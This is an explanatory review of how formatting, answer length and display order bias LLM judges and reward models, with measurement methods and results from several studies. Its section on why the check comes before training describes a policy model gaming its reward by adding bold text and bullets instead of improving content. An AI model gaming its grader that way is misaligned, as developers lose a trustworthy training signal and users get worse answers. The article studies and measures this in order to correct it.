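# How Formatting and Answer Order Change the Scores of LLM Judges and Reward Models

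## What is being tested, and how a shift in score is measured

LLM judges and reward models automatically grade text written by language models. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. A reward model is a network trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers to give any new answer a numerical score. Both stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Benchmarks use them to rank models, and AI developers use them to give feedback on a model's answers during training.

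LLM judges and reward models can change their scores even when the content of an answer doesn't change. Splitting a paragraph into bullets, bolding a phrase, adding blank lines or showing an answer second instead of first is sometimes enough to change the verdict. Some of these shifts are reasonable. A recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a list. Many others occur because the grader scores the same input differently on repeated runs. Telling these cases apart takes a careful comparison and a few definitions.

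### The graders

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, represents a judge as a function, $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, that takes candidate answers and returns scores, a ranking or a selection. Judging one candidate is called single-answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. The number of candidates limits which faults are possible. Display order can affect the result only when the judge sees at least two answers. A judge that sees a single answer has no other answer to compare it with, so it needs another standard.

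That standard is often a rubric, a set of written criteria in the judge's prompt. An LLM judge that uses one is called a rubric grader. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) tested rubric graders on two different tasks, scoring school essays from 1 to 6 and deciding, yes or no, whether a model's response broke a safety policy.

Reward models usually get their numbers by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, set it out as follows. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $a^1$ and $a^2$ with rewards $r(x,a^1)$ and $r(x,a^2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $a^1$ is

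$$P(a^1 \succ a^2) = \frac{e^{r(x,a^1)}}{e^{r(x,a^1)} + e^{r(x,a^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a^1) - r(x,a^2))}}.$$

An answer's probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To train the model, developers take answer pairs with known winners and adjust the network to assign those winners as high a probability as possible.

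This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for preferring an answer from bad ones. If the preferred answers in the data happen to have more bold text, the network can fit the data better by adding a little to the score of answers that use bold. If it adds 0.5, an answer in bold has a 62% predicted chance of being preferred to the same answer without bold, and an answer whose content scores 0.5 less than that of a rival without bold can tie with it by using bold.

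Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary Bradley-Terry models and four other kinds of grader: a reward model with separate outputs for several attributes, a preference model that reads both answers together, a critic that writes out its verdict, and a reward that they computed from the output probabilities of a chat model. A grader's design affects which biases a tester can look for. For example, a preference model that reads both answers at once can have a position bias, but a reward model that scores each answer in a separate pass cannot, because its input contains only one answer.

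### Why the check comes before training

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Zhang and colleagues argue that format biases are especially dangerous here because a policy can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content. In markdown, the plain-text notation that chat models use for formatting, asterisks mark bold text. The policy can therefore gain the 0.5 premium for bold by adding a few asterisks, while gaining 0.5 through content might take facts it doesn't have. In online training, the reward model keeps scoring new answers from the current policy, so each round can reinforce the habit that the last round rewarded.

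A biased reward is also harder to correct for than a biased judge, because training changes the policy, whereas anyone can grade benchmark answers again with a better judge. During training, the reward curve rises in much the same way whether the answers improve or just contain more formatting. The bias is also harder to check from the policy's own output after training, because once nearly every sample has bullets, few plain answers remain for comparison. Running a few hundred comparisons before training is much less work than dealing with these problems afterward.

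### When format is part of the answer

A presentation perturbation is a change to the layout, markup or order of answers that leaves their content the same. Format bias is a shift in scores that comes from markup or layout and that the task does not justify. The words "does not justify" carry most of the weight in that definition, as a short example makes plain. Someone asks how to descale a kettle, and gets one of these:

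> Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar, bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour. Then pour the liquid away and boil fresh water twice to rinse.

> - Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar.
> - Bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour.
> - Pour the liquid away.
> - Boil fresh water twice to rinse.

Whether a preference for the bulleted version or the prose version is a bias depends on what the user requested and what question the grader has to answer. If the user asked for a list of steps, the bulleted version is better and should score higher. If the user wanted a sentence or two to paste into a text message, the prose is better. If the grader only has to decide whether the advice is correct, both versions must get the same score. If the user expressed no preference about form, a person standing at the sink would probably find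 the list a bit easier to follow, but it is unclear how much credit that deserves.

Some cases are clear, however. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the bold pattern with a request to sort a headline into a news category. Both answers are "Arts & Culture", but the preferred one is in bold. It is hard to see how the bold helps a reader. Dev and colleagues change the layout by adding blank lines between paragraphs, clusters of spaces within a line, and indentation at the start of a line. None of these changes can make a response more or less of a safety violation.

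For the unclear cases, a tester needs human judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed two human annotators 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and asked which they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of five LLM judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the gap is due to bias rather than a readability advantage that people share.

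That is probably right for the judges near the top of the range, but the human baseline is weak. One of the two annotators was the author, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even if all 60 human verdicts were independent, a 95% interval around 57% would run from about 44% to 70%, which leaves the judge at 73% only just outside. On mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version in every comparison, whereas on creative writing Claude had no net preference and Gemini only a mild one. A judge that partly tracks real readability would produce roughly this pattern, as Soumik grants. The human sample is too small to split by topic, so it cannot show how much of the preference on technical questions is deserved. It is safer to count the excess over the human rate as bias and to treat its size as uncertain.

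### Building a matched pair

A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ only in the feature under test. There are several ways to make such a pair incorrectly.

To build test pairs, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from real user conversations, had seven small open models answer them, kept the answers that contained a given pattern, and removed the pattern. This gave them 200 pairs for each of six patterns: bold, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". With deletion, the formatted version is something a model actually wrote. But deletion also introduces a selection effect, because models tend to put lists where lists fit. The plain version may therefore be slightly worse, and some of the measured preference may be legitimate. Adding bullets to plain answers has the opposite problem, since some will end up where no writer would have put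 them. Soumik had a model write both versions of 50 answers, ten in each of five subject areas, which controls the mix of topics but makes the text more artificial.

Next, the tester changes only one feature. Zhang and colleagues' example of a list from existing preference data shows how easily several features can differ at once. The user asks for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer opens with "Sure", introduces the list in a full sentence and then numbers the countries, while the rejected answer is just five names separated by commas. The answers differ in numbering, tone, length and the countries listed, and the paper uses the same preferred answer again to illustrate an affirmative tone. A preference between two such answers is evidence about all these differences together, so counting bullets in winning answers cannot replace comparing matched pairs.

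The next step is to check that the content is unchanged. If the edit affects only spacing or asterisks, a script can confirm that the sequence of words is identical. Turning bullets into prose often changes the words too, and the two kettle answers above differ by one "then" and one "and". Deleting markup can also remove information that only the layout conveyed, such as which column a figure belongs to. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the altered versions and Gemini 3 Pro check them, and then a human reviewer could accept, edit or reject each one. On their three text benchmarks, the reviewer accepted everything without edits. On long transcripts of AI agents, where the edits had to insert a breach of the rubric, people changed 14 of 16. Those edits are much harder than changing white space, but the result is still a good reason not to trust an unreviewed rewrite.

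A reward model or single-answer judge scores the two versions separately, and the tester subtracts one score from the other. With a pairwise judge, the tester can either compare the two versions directly, so that only format differs, or compare each version with the same third answer and check whether the result changes. Zhang and colleagues give examples of the second design, in which GPT-4 ranked an answer below a rival, then above it once the answer had bold text or lists. Direct comparison is more sensitive, but it pushes the judge to choose between answers that differ only in format. Comparison with a third answer is closer to what happens on a leaderboard.

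In any pairwise design, each version must also appear equally often in each slot. In Soumik's original set, the markdown version was always in slot A, so a preference for markdown would have looked the same as a preference for the first slot. Adding a mirrored copy of every pair fixed this. If markdown adds $m$ to a judge's preference and the first slot adds $s$, the original pairs measure $m + s$, the mirrored pairs measure $m - s$, and the average is $m$ (as long as the two effects simply add up). An earlier analysis of answer length for the same paper treated the answer in slot A as the longer one, although this was true in only 34 of 50 pairs. The paper's list of main claims still includes the claim that all five judges disfavour longer answers, but in the corrected figures three of the five favour them.

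The last step is to grade the same input again and see how often the verdict changes. Without this repeat baseline, ordinary variation between runs is easy to mistake for a layout effect. When Dev and colleagues made three kinds of layout change to school essays, four LLM judges gave the expected mark 35%, 52.5% and 40% of the time on average. The judges gave the expected mark only 37.5% of the time on exact duplicates of the essays, so the low rates after layout changes are not, by themselves, evidence of a layout effect.

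### Measures for a change of format

The simplest summary of a set of matched pairs is the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win:

$$w = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use this measure. If format makes no difference, $w$ should be close to 50%.

Soumik instead uses a signed bias score, $b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers other})$, where the target is the version with the feature under test. The score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no net preference. Because the shares of wins, losses and ties add up to one, $w = (1 + b)/2$, so either measure can be converted to the other to compare studies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% win rate for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' test is a bias score of +0.79.

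A judge can have a win rate of 50% whether or not formatting affects its choices. It gets 50% if it calls every pair a tie, and also if it strongly favours lists on half the questions and strongly disfavours them on the other half. For reward models, the win rate records only which answer scored higher. A model that gives every bold answer 0.01 more than the same answer without bold has a win rate of 100%, although by the Bradley-Terry formula that gap corresponds to a preference of 50.25%. A high win rate for a reward model shows that the effect is consistent in direction. Whether the effect is big enough to matter depends on how the reward gap compares with the gaps that real differences in content produce.

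### Measures for a change of order

To measure the effect of order, the tester shows the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes. The first-shown rate is the share of verdicts, excluding ties, that favor the answer shown first.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Soumik's, under the same main title), use three measures of their own:

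- Repetition stability: grade the same input several times, take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and average this over all inputs. A score of 1 means that the judge never wavered.
- Position consistency: the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders. In a plain two-way choice this is one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness: a score from −1 to +1 for the direction of the inconsistency. Negative values mean that the judge leans towards the first answer (primacy), positive values that it leans towards the second (recency).

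The formula for preference fairness looks forbidding. It multiplies the count of recency pairs by their share among the inconsistent pairs, subtracts the same product for primacy pairs, and rescales the result. A line of algebra makes it friendlier. With $R$ recency pairs and $P$ primacy pairs, the raw score is

$$R \cdot \frac{R}{R+P} - P \cdot \frac{P}{R+P} = \frac{R^2 - P^2}{R+P} = R - P.$$

Shi and colleagues reserve scores of ±1 for a judge that picks the same position on every pair, so under their interpretation the rescaled score is $(R - P)/n$ for $n$ pairs. If a judge is consistent on 76 of 100 pairs, picks the first answer both times on 18 and picks the second both times on 6, its preference fairness is $(6 - 18)/100 = -0.12$. GPT-4o's reported values on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, match this example, with a consistency of 0.76 and a fairness of −0.12.

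### How much of it is noise

To interpret these order measures, a tester needs to know how often the judge disagrees with itself when the order stays the same. A judge that picks answer A 70% of the time, whichever slot A is in, has no position bias. But if it sees the pair once in each order, there is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that it picks A and then B, and another 21% chance that it picks B and then A. It therefore contradicts itself on 42% of pairs, which a tester who ignores this randomness would report as severe position bias.

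The remedy is to check which position the judge favors when its choices are inconsistent, and to repeat comparisons in the same order. This judge's inconsistent pairs are split evenly between primacy and recency, so its preference fairness is zero, and showing it the same order twice also gives 42% disagreement. The table compares it with two other invented judges. All percentages assume independent runs and no ties.

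| Judge | Disagreement on identical repeats | Flip rate | First-shown rate | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks answer A 70% of the time in either order | 42% | 42% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the first-shown answer 70% of the time, whatever it contains | 42% | 58% | 70% | −0.40 |
| Never wavers on repeats; of 100 pairs, 76 consistent, 18 to the first slot, 6 to the second | 0% | 24% | 56% | −0.12 |

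The judge in the top row looks worse than the one in the bottom row if we compare only their flip rates, even though only the bottom one has a position bias.

Subtracting the repeat baseline from the flip rate removes the judge's own noise, but it also makes small order effects hard to see. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks a given answer when it comes first, and $q$ the probability when it comes second. The flip rate is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, and the repeat baseline, averaged over the two orders, is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. The difference is $(p - q)^2$. A judge that picks an answer 60% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second therefore flips only one percentage point more often than it would from noise alone. The same judge's first-shown rate is 55%, five points above the 50% expected without an order effect. However, the first-shown rate can miss order effects that vary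 by question, because a lean towards the first slot on some questions cancels a lean towards the second on others. The squared differences don't cancel, so a test of order effects needs both numbers.

Shi and colleagues first ran each input three times on a sample of questions, and they conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench. If the shortfall from 1 comes from inputs where the three runs split two to one, 9% of inputs split this way and any two runs disagreed about 6% of the time. GPT-4's flip rate was 18%, so order clearly added to the flips, but repetition alone would have produced about a third of them.

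*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of repeat noise so far. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at the default temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of words). The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% across the two.

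In this study, flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the majority verdict, so the judge with the 70/30 split would score 30%, not 42%. Yagubyan interprets the average flip rate of 13.6% as one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run. This slightly understates the problem, because two runs can disagree with each other more often than a single run differs from the majority. For verdicts without ties, the average implies that two runs disagree between 13.6% and 23.5% of the time, depending on how evenly the noise is spread over tasks.

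Flip rates varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because "tie" is a third outcome, so the most common verdict can have less than half the votes. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, so a baseline measured at one setting is not reliable for another.

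The repeats also differed in input because Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first, so any order effect is mixed in with the noise. The paper reports that "A" won the majority on 72% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and treats this as a preference for the first position. However, it uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, and shuffling means that GPT-4o-mini's answer was not always first. Yagubyan concedes that GPT-4o-mini favoring its own answers could explain part of the result, so the 72% is best left out of any tally of position bias.

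Yagubyan deliberately chose answers that were close in quality. When the judges scored them one at a time, the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Judges are presumably steadier when one answer is plainly better. But the two versions in a formatting test's matched pair are even closer, because they have the same content by design, so the 13.6% may well be too low for such pairs. No published average can replace repeats on the matched pairs themselves, with the same judge, temperature and prompt. The prompt matters because a second wording with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

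Sampling error also affects these scores. With 200 pairs and few ties, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, an unbiased grader will have a win rate between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs, so a win rate of 55% is no evidence of a preference. Soumik tested 50 pairs in both orders, which leaves a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.3 around a bias score near zero. Dev and colleagues tested each layout change on ten essays, so one changed mark moves a judge's result by ten percentage points.

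## Experiments that change only the formatting of an answer

Matched pairs give the cleanest evidence of format bias, but they can't show whether formatting would outweigh a real difference in quality, because neither answer is better. To test this, researchers present the wrong answer more elaborately and count how often the grader picks it.

### Taking bold and lists out of real answers

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave seven graders their 200 matched pairs for each pattern. The table covers the four patterns that concern format rather than tone, and shows how often the version that kept the pattern won.

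| Grader | Type | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | Critic that writes out a verdict | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | Preference model that reads both answers together | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after further training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
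| ArmoRM | Reward model with separate attribute scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr | Reward computed from a chat model's probabilities | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Six of the seven graders chose the bold version in more than three-quarters of pairs. Removing bold deletes only the asterisks, so lost content is unlikely to explain this preference. Five graders clearly favored lists, while ArmoRM and Zephyr split evenly. The graders differed widely on emoji. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the version with emoji, while FsfairX rejected it 85% of the time. The link results are less reliable than the others because deleting a link also removes an address that the reader may want.

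Zhang and colleagues treat a low win rate for formatted answers as neutral in two of their conclusions, though by their own standard an unbiased grader should produce a rate near 50%. They describe FsfairX as biased on every pattern except emoji and exclamation marks, but it rejects 85% of the answers with emoji. They also credit ArmoRM's separate attribute scores with reducing its format bias. ArmoRM does look neutral on lists and emoji, but it nearly always scores answers with bold higher and usually scores answers with a link lower.

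The OffsetBias row is the most useful one for anybody who plans to repair a grader. Its developers took FsfairX and trained it further on data meant to remove several known biases, but they did not target markup. The preference for bold weakened, from 95.5% to 77.5%. The preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%, which is too large a change to put down to a sample of 200 pairs. Training against one set of biases can evidently strengthen another, and a developer who tests only for the biases on the original list won't notice. (It doesn't take much data to create such a preference either, as Zhang and colleagues' training experiments show.)

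All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so these win rates are outdated as estimates for graders in use today. They are still good evidence that format preferences differ between graders in strength and even in direction.

### Markdown against plain prose

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested newer judges and changed the whole presentation at once, with headings, bullets and bold in one version and plain prose in the other. The table gives bias scores averaged over both display orders. Positive values mean a preference for markdown.

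| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
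| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

The scores in the bottom row correspond to win rates from 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 55% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's overall score is too small to distinguish from zero with 50 questions. Opposite preferences may also cancel out in that score, because GPT-4o leaned towards markdown on factual questions and towards prose in creative writing. But each topic has only ten questions, so a score near zero in any one cell has a margin of error of at least 0.4.

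This table provides no evidence that newer judges have less format bias. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five and has the weakest preference for markdown, Llama 3.3 came next and has a moderate one, and the three models from 2025 have the strongest. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and developers have since released several more generations.

Soumik is the paper's only author, and the paper contradicts itself in several places besides its treatment of answer length. According to the methods section, the markdown answer is always in slot A, but an appendix describes the mirrored pairs. The number of mitigation results that remain significant after a correction for multiple testing is three in one passage and two in another. Soumik also claims that style bias exceeds length bias for every judge, but Llama scored +0.40 for markdown and +0.44 for longer answers. The markdown scores are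 more consistent than the text, since the five topic scores average exactly to the overall score for all five judges. The direction and rough size of the effect are probably right for Claude and the two Gemini models, on this set of questions and with answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote.

### Do people like the same things?

One could object that these experiments measure good judgment, since graders learn from people's preferences and should favour the more readable of two otherwise equal answers.

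To settle the point, Soumik compared the judges with human annotators. The two annotators chose markdown less often than four of the five judges did, one of them 63% of the time and the other exactly half the time. Soumik dropped the verdicts of a third volunteer, who picked the answer on the same side for all 30 pairs. The two annotators showed no clear preference for markdown even though they saw it rendered, with headings and bullets, whereas a language model receives the raw asterisks and hash signs.

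The annotators saw the two versions in shuffled order, but each judge seems to have seen them in only one order, probably the original one with markdown first. The judges' percentages are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each judge gave one verdict per pair. This difference may explain much of the gap between Llama and the annotators. On the 30 pairs, Llama chose markdown 73% of the time and prose 3%, a bias score of +0.70, but over all 50 pairs in both orders its score was +0.40. That is a win rate of 70%, at the upper end of the plausible range for the annotators. Claude and the two Gemini models have win rates of 84% to 88% even after averaging over both orders, so they still appear to favor markdown more than the annotators did.

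A larger comparison with human raters suggests the opposite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers, including structure, meaning bulleted or numbered lists in place of prose. The study used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. A language model rewrote a prose answer as a list, then rewrote the list as prose. The test compared these two rewrites, so both carried the rewriting model's habits. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) graded the answers. For each pair, three people recruited online also chose the better answer or called a tie, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

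The graders chose the list version 89.5% of the time, much like the results for lists in Zhang and colleagues' table. That rate alone doesn't establish a strong bias, because the reward models usually agreed with the human majority. They disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features, compared with above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

If two sets of verdicts disagree on 15% of pairs, their rates of choosing the list can differ by at most 15 points. So if 89.5% is right for the reward models, people chose the list on at least roughly three-quarters of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people and the reward models chose the list equally often in a later part of the study, where they disagreed on 12.6% of pairs. Retraining the reward models to reward lists less raised the disagreement to 17.3%.

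Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants favoured lists, while Soumik's annotators barely preferred markdown, partly because the questions differ. Short factual questions suit a list, and Soumik's set included creative writing. A list also adds less formatting than headings, bullets and bold combined. The instructions may have contributed too, since Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" of the answers, which probably made the list count for more when it was the only real difference. In the reward models' training data, where answers differ in many ways at once, human annotators chose the list-formatted answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had list formatting.

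The objection is partly right. For lists that answer short questions, much of what a matched-pair test counts as bias is a preference that ordinary readers share. If lists win 89.5% of the time, treating all 39.5 points above 50% as bias overstates the bias.

The reward models' low disagreement with people is no evidence that they can identify the questions where people wanted prose, because a shared average preference for lists could produce it. Suppose people also chose the list on 89.5% of the pairs. A grader that always picked the list would then disagree with them on only 10.5% of the pairs, which is less than the 12.6% to 15% that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

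Shared taste also can't explain why graders disagree so much. The version with emoji had a win rate of 15% with FsfairX and 97.25% with Skywork-Critic, and at most one of these can be close to what people want. In creative writing, GPT-4o leaned towards prose and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards markdown. Zephyr rejected bold text in most pairs, while ArmoRM chose it in nearly all of them. These preferences seem to be accidental results of each grader's training more than signs of a common standard of readability.

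Even a formatting preference that everyone shares can do harm if a grader gives it too much weight. Most people would accept layout as a tie-breaker between two correct answers, but wouldn't want it to make up for an error.

### Giving the wrong answer the better presentation

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *RM-Bench* around that possibility. Its 1,381 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each has a correct and an incorrect answer. Earlier benchmarks usually took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead used GPT-4o for both answers wherever they could.

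The researchers obtained the wrong answers differently in each domain. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked that the error was there. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right one and a wrong one. In the safety domain, the correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, and the wrong one is a harmful answer from an uncensored model. For requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct response is to help and the wrong one is to refuse.

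GPT-4o tends to write long answers with markdown, so the original answers served as the detailed markdown version. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove the markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt has three styles of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons. The reward model is right in a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher.

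Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of prompts on which the correct answer wins when it has style $i$ and the incorrect answer has style $j$, with 1 for concise, 2 for detailed plain and 3 for detailed markdown. The benchmark reports three averages:

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{a_{21} + a_{31} + a_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{a_{11} + a_{22} + a_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{23}}{3}.$$

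In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones, the styles match, and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would get about the same score on all three.

Here is one grid with invented numbers, chosen so that the averages resemble those of real reward models.

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed plain | Incorrect: detailed markdown |
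|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | 70% | 42% | 27% |
| **Correct: detailed plain** | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| **Correct: detailed markdown** | 95% | 82% | 74% |

The easy score is (90 + 95 + 82)/3 = 89%, the normal score is (70 + 72 + 74)/3 = 72%, and the hard score is (42 + 27 + 60)/3 = 43%.

### Separating markdown from length

A hard score of 43% could result from a bias toward markdown or toward long answers, and the individual cells separate the two effects. In the top row, the correct answer stays concise while the incorrect one changes from concise to detailed plain text, and accuracy falls from 70% to 42%. This 28-point drop is the effect of length and the extra detail that comes with it. In the middle row, the correct answer stays detailed and plain, and adding markdown to the incorrect one lowers accuracy by 12 points, from 72% to 60%.

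Only one of the three hard comparisons, detailed plain against detailed markdown, does not involve a difference in length. In this grid it accounts for 4 of the 29 points between the normal score and the hard score, so most of the apparent style bias is a length bias. If the three hard cells were 65%, 34% and 30% instead of 42%, 27% and 60%, the hard score would still be 43%, but the length step would lower accuracy by only 5 points and the markdown step would lower it by 42. Two reward models with the same hard score can therefore have quite different faults that need different remedies.

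Even the markdown step in RM-Bench involves differences in length as well as markup. Liu and colleagues report average lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In the comparison meant to isolate markdown, the incorrect markdown answer is 39% longer than the correct plain answer in chat, 44% longer in mathematics and 155% longer in safety, but only 5% longer in code.

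The plain versions also lost some content along with the markup. One of the chat prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain version leaves out all of this apparatus. A reward model that scores the markdown version higher may be rewarding the fuller explanation rather than the formatting.

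The concise answers raise a related problem because they are much shorter than the detailed ones. In chat, they average 40 tokens, while the detailed plain answers average 351 when correct and 406 when incorrect. A user might reasonably prefer a full page with one factual mistake to a single accurate sentence. RM-Bench counts that preference as an error, which is a defensible rule but not the only one. The rule is easier to accept in mathematics and code, where a wrong result or a program that fails its tests is usually useless, however well explained.

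### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The table gives overall scores from Liu and colleagues and from two other papers. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained small reward models to test a new way of condensing an answer into one score. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model normally, then again with its training examples weighted differently to reduce style bias. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

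| Reward model | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Liu and colleagues | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias | Liu and colleagues | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX | Liu and colleagues | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Liu and colleagues | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |
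| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard design | Miao and colleagues | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdaJudge design | Miao and colleagues | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | Wang and colleagues | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | Wang and colleagues | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Skywork-Reward had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models in the 2024 paper, but its hard score was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The Tulu model scored far lower, at 15.5%. When both answers had the same style, it was right only slightly more often than chance, so in practice it was mostly scoring length and markdown.

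A high hard score can also reflect a bias. SOLAR scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and 57.5% on the easy ones, so it seems to favour plainer or shorter answers. The easy score minus the hard score is a better guide than the hard score alone. This gap is 42 points for Skywork-Reward, 25 for Nemotron and −12 for SOLAR. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reweighting cut the gap from 45 points to 17 and left the normal score almost unchanged. The reweighted model distinguishes right from wrong answers about as well as the original, but presentation affects its choices much less.

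A model's overall average can rise even as the model becomes much more dependent on style. When Miao and colleagues applied their new design to a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, its average rose from 58.0% to 59.8% because it gained on the easy and normal comparisons, but its hard score dropped from 34.7% to 21.1%.

OffsetBias scored higher on RM-Bench's hard comparisons than FsfairX, the model it came from (50.2% against 43.3%), but it had a stronger preference for lists in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. The most likely explanation is that two of the three hard comparisons involve a large difference in length, so a model can improve on them without reducing its preference for lists. OffsetBias did, however, have a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX. Even so, an RM-Bench score is not a substitute for a matched-pair test of a particular kind of markup.

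Both 2026 papers started from modest open models released in 2024 or 2025 and trained them on public preference data, so the 2026 rows don't represent the best reward models of that year. Wang and colleagues say that a different family of reward models, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, resists length and format bias best on this benchmark. But the two papers show that someone who trains a reward model on public data by the usual method can still expect a hard score below 50%.

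### Close cases and overturned verdicts

Formatting may only decide between answers that are about equally good, or it may also make a grader reject a correct answer that it would otherwise have accepted. Which of these is true depends on how close in quality two answers must be to count as about equally good.

Liu and colleagues' cat question illustrates the effect of presentation, although the feature involved is length. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding an empty closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66. The factual error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while the empty clause raised it by 0.19. A physics teacher would see a large difference between the first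 two sentences, but the reward model scored them so closely that almost any change in presentation could have determined which scored higher.

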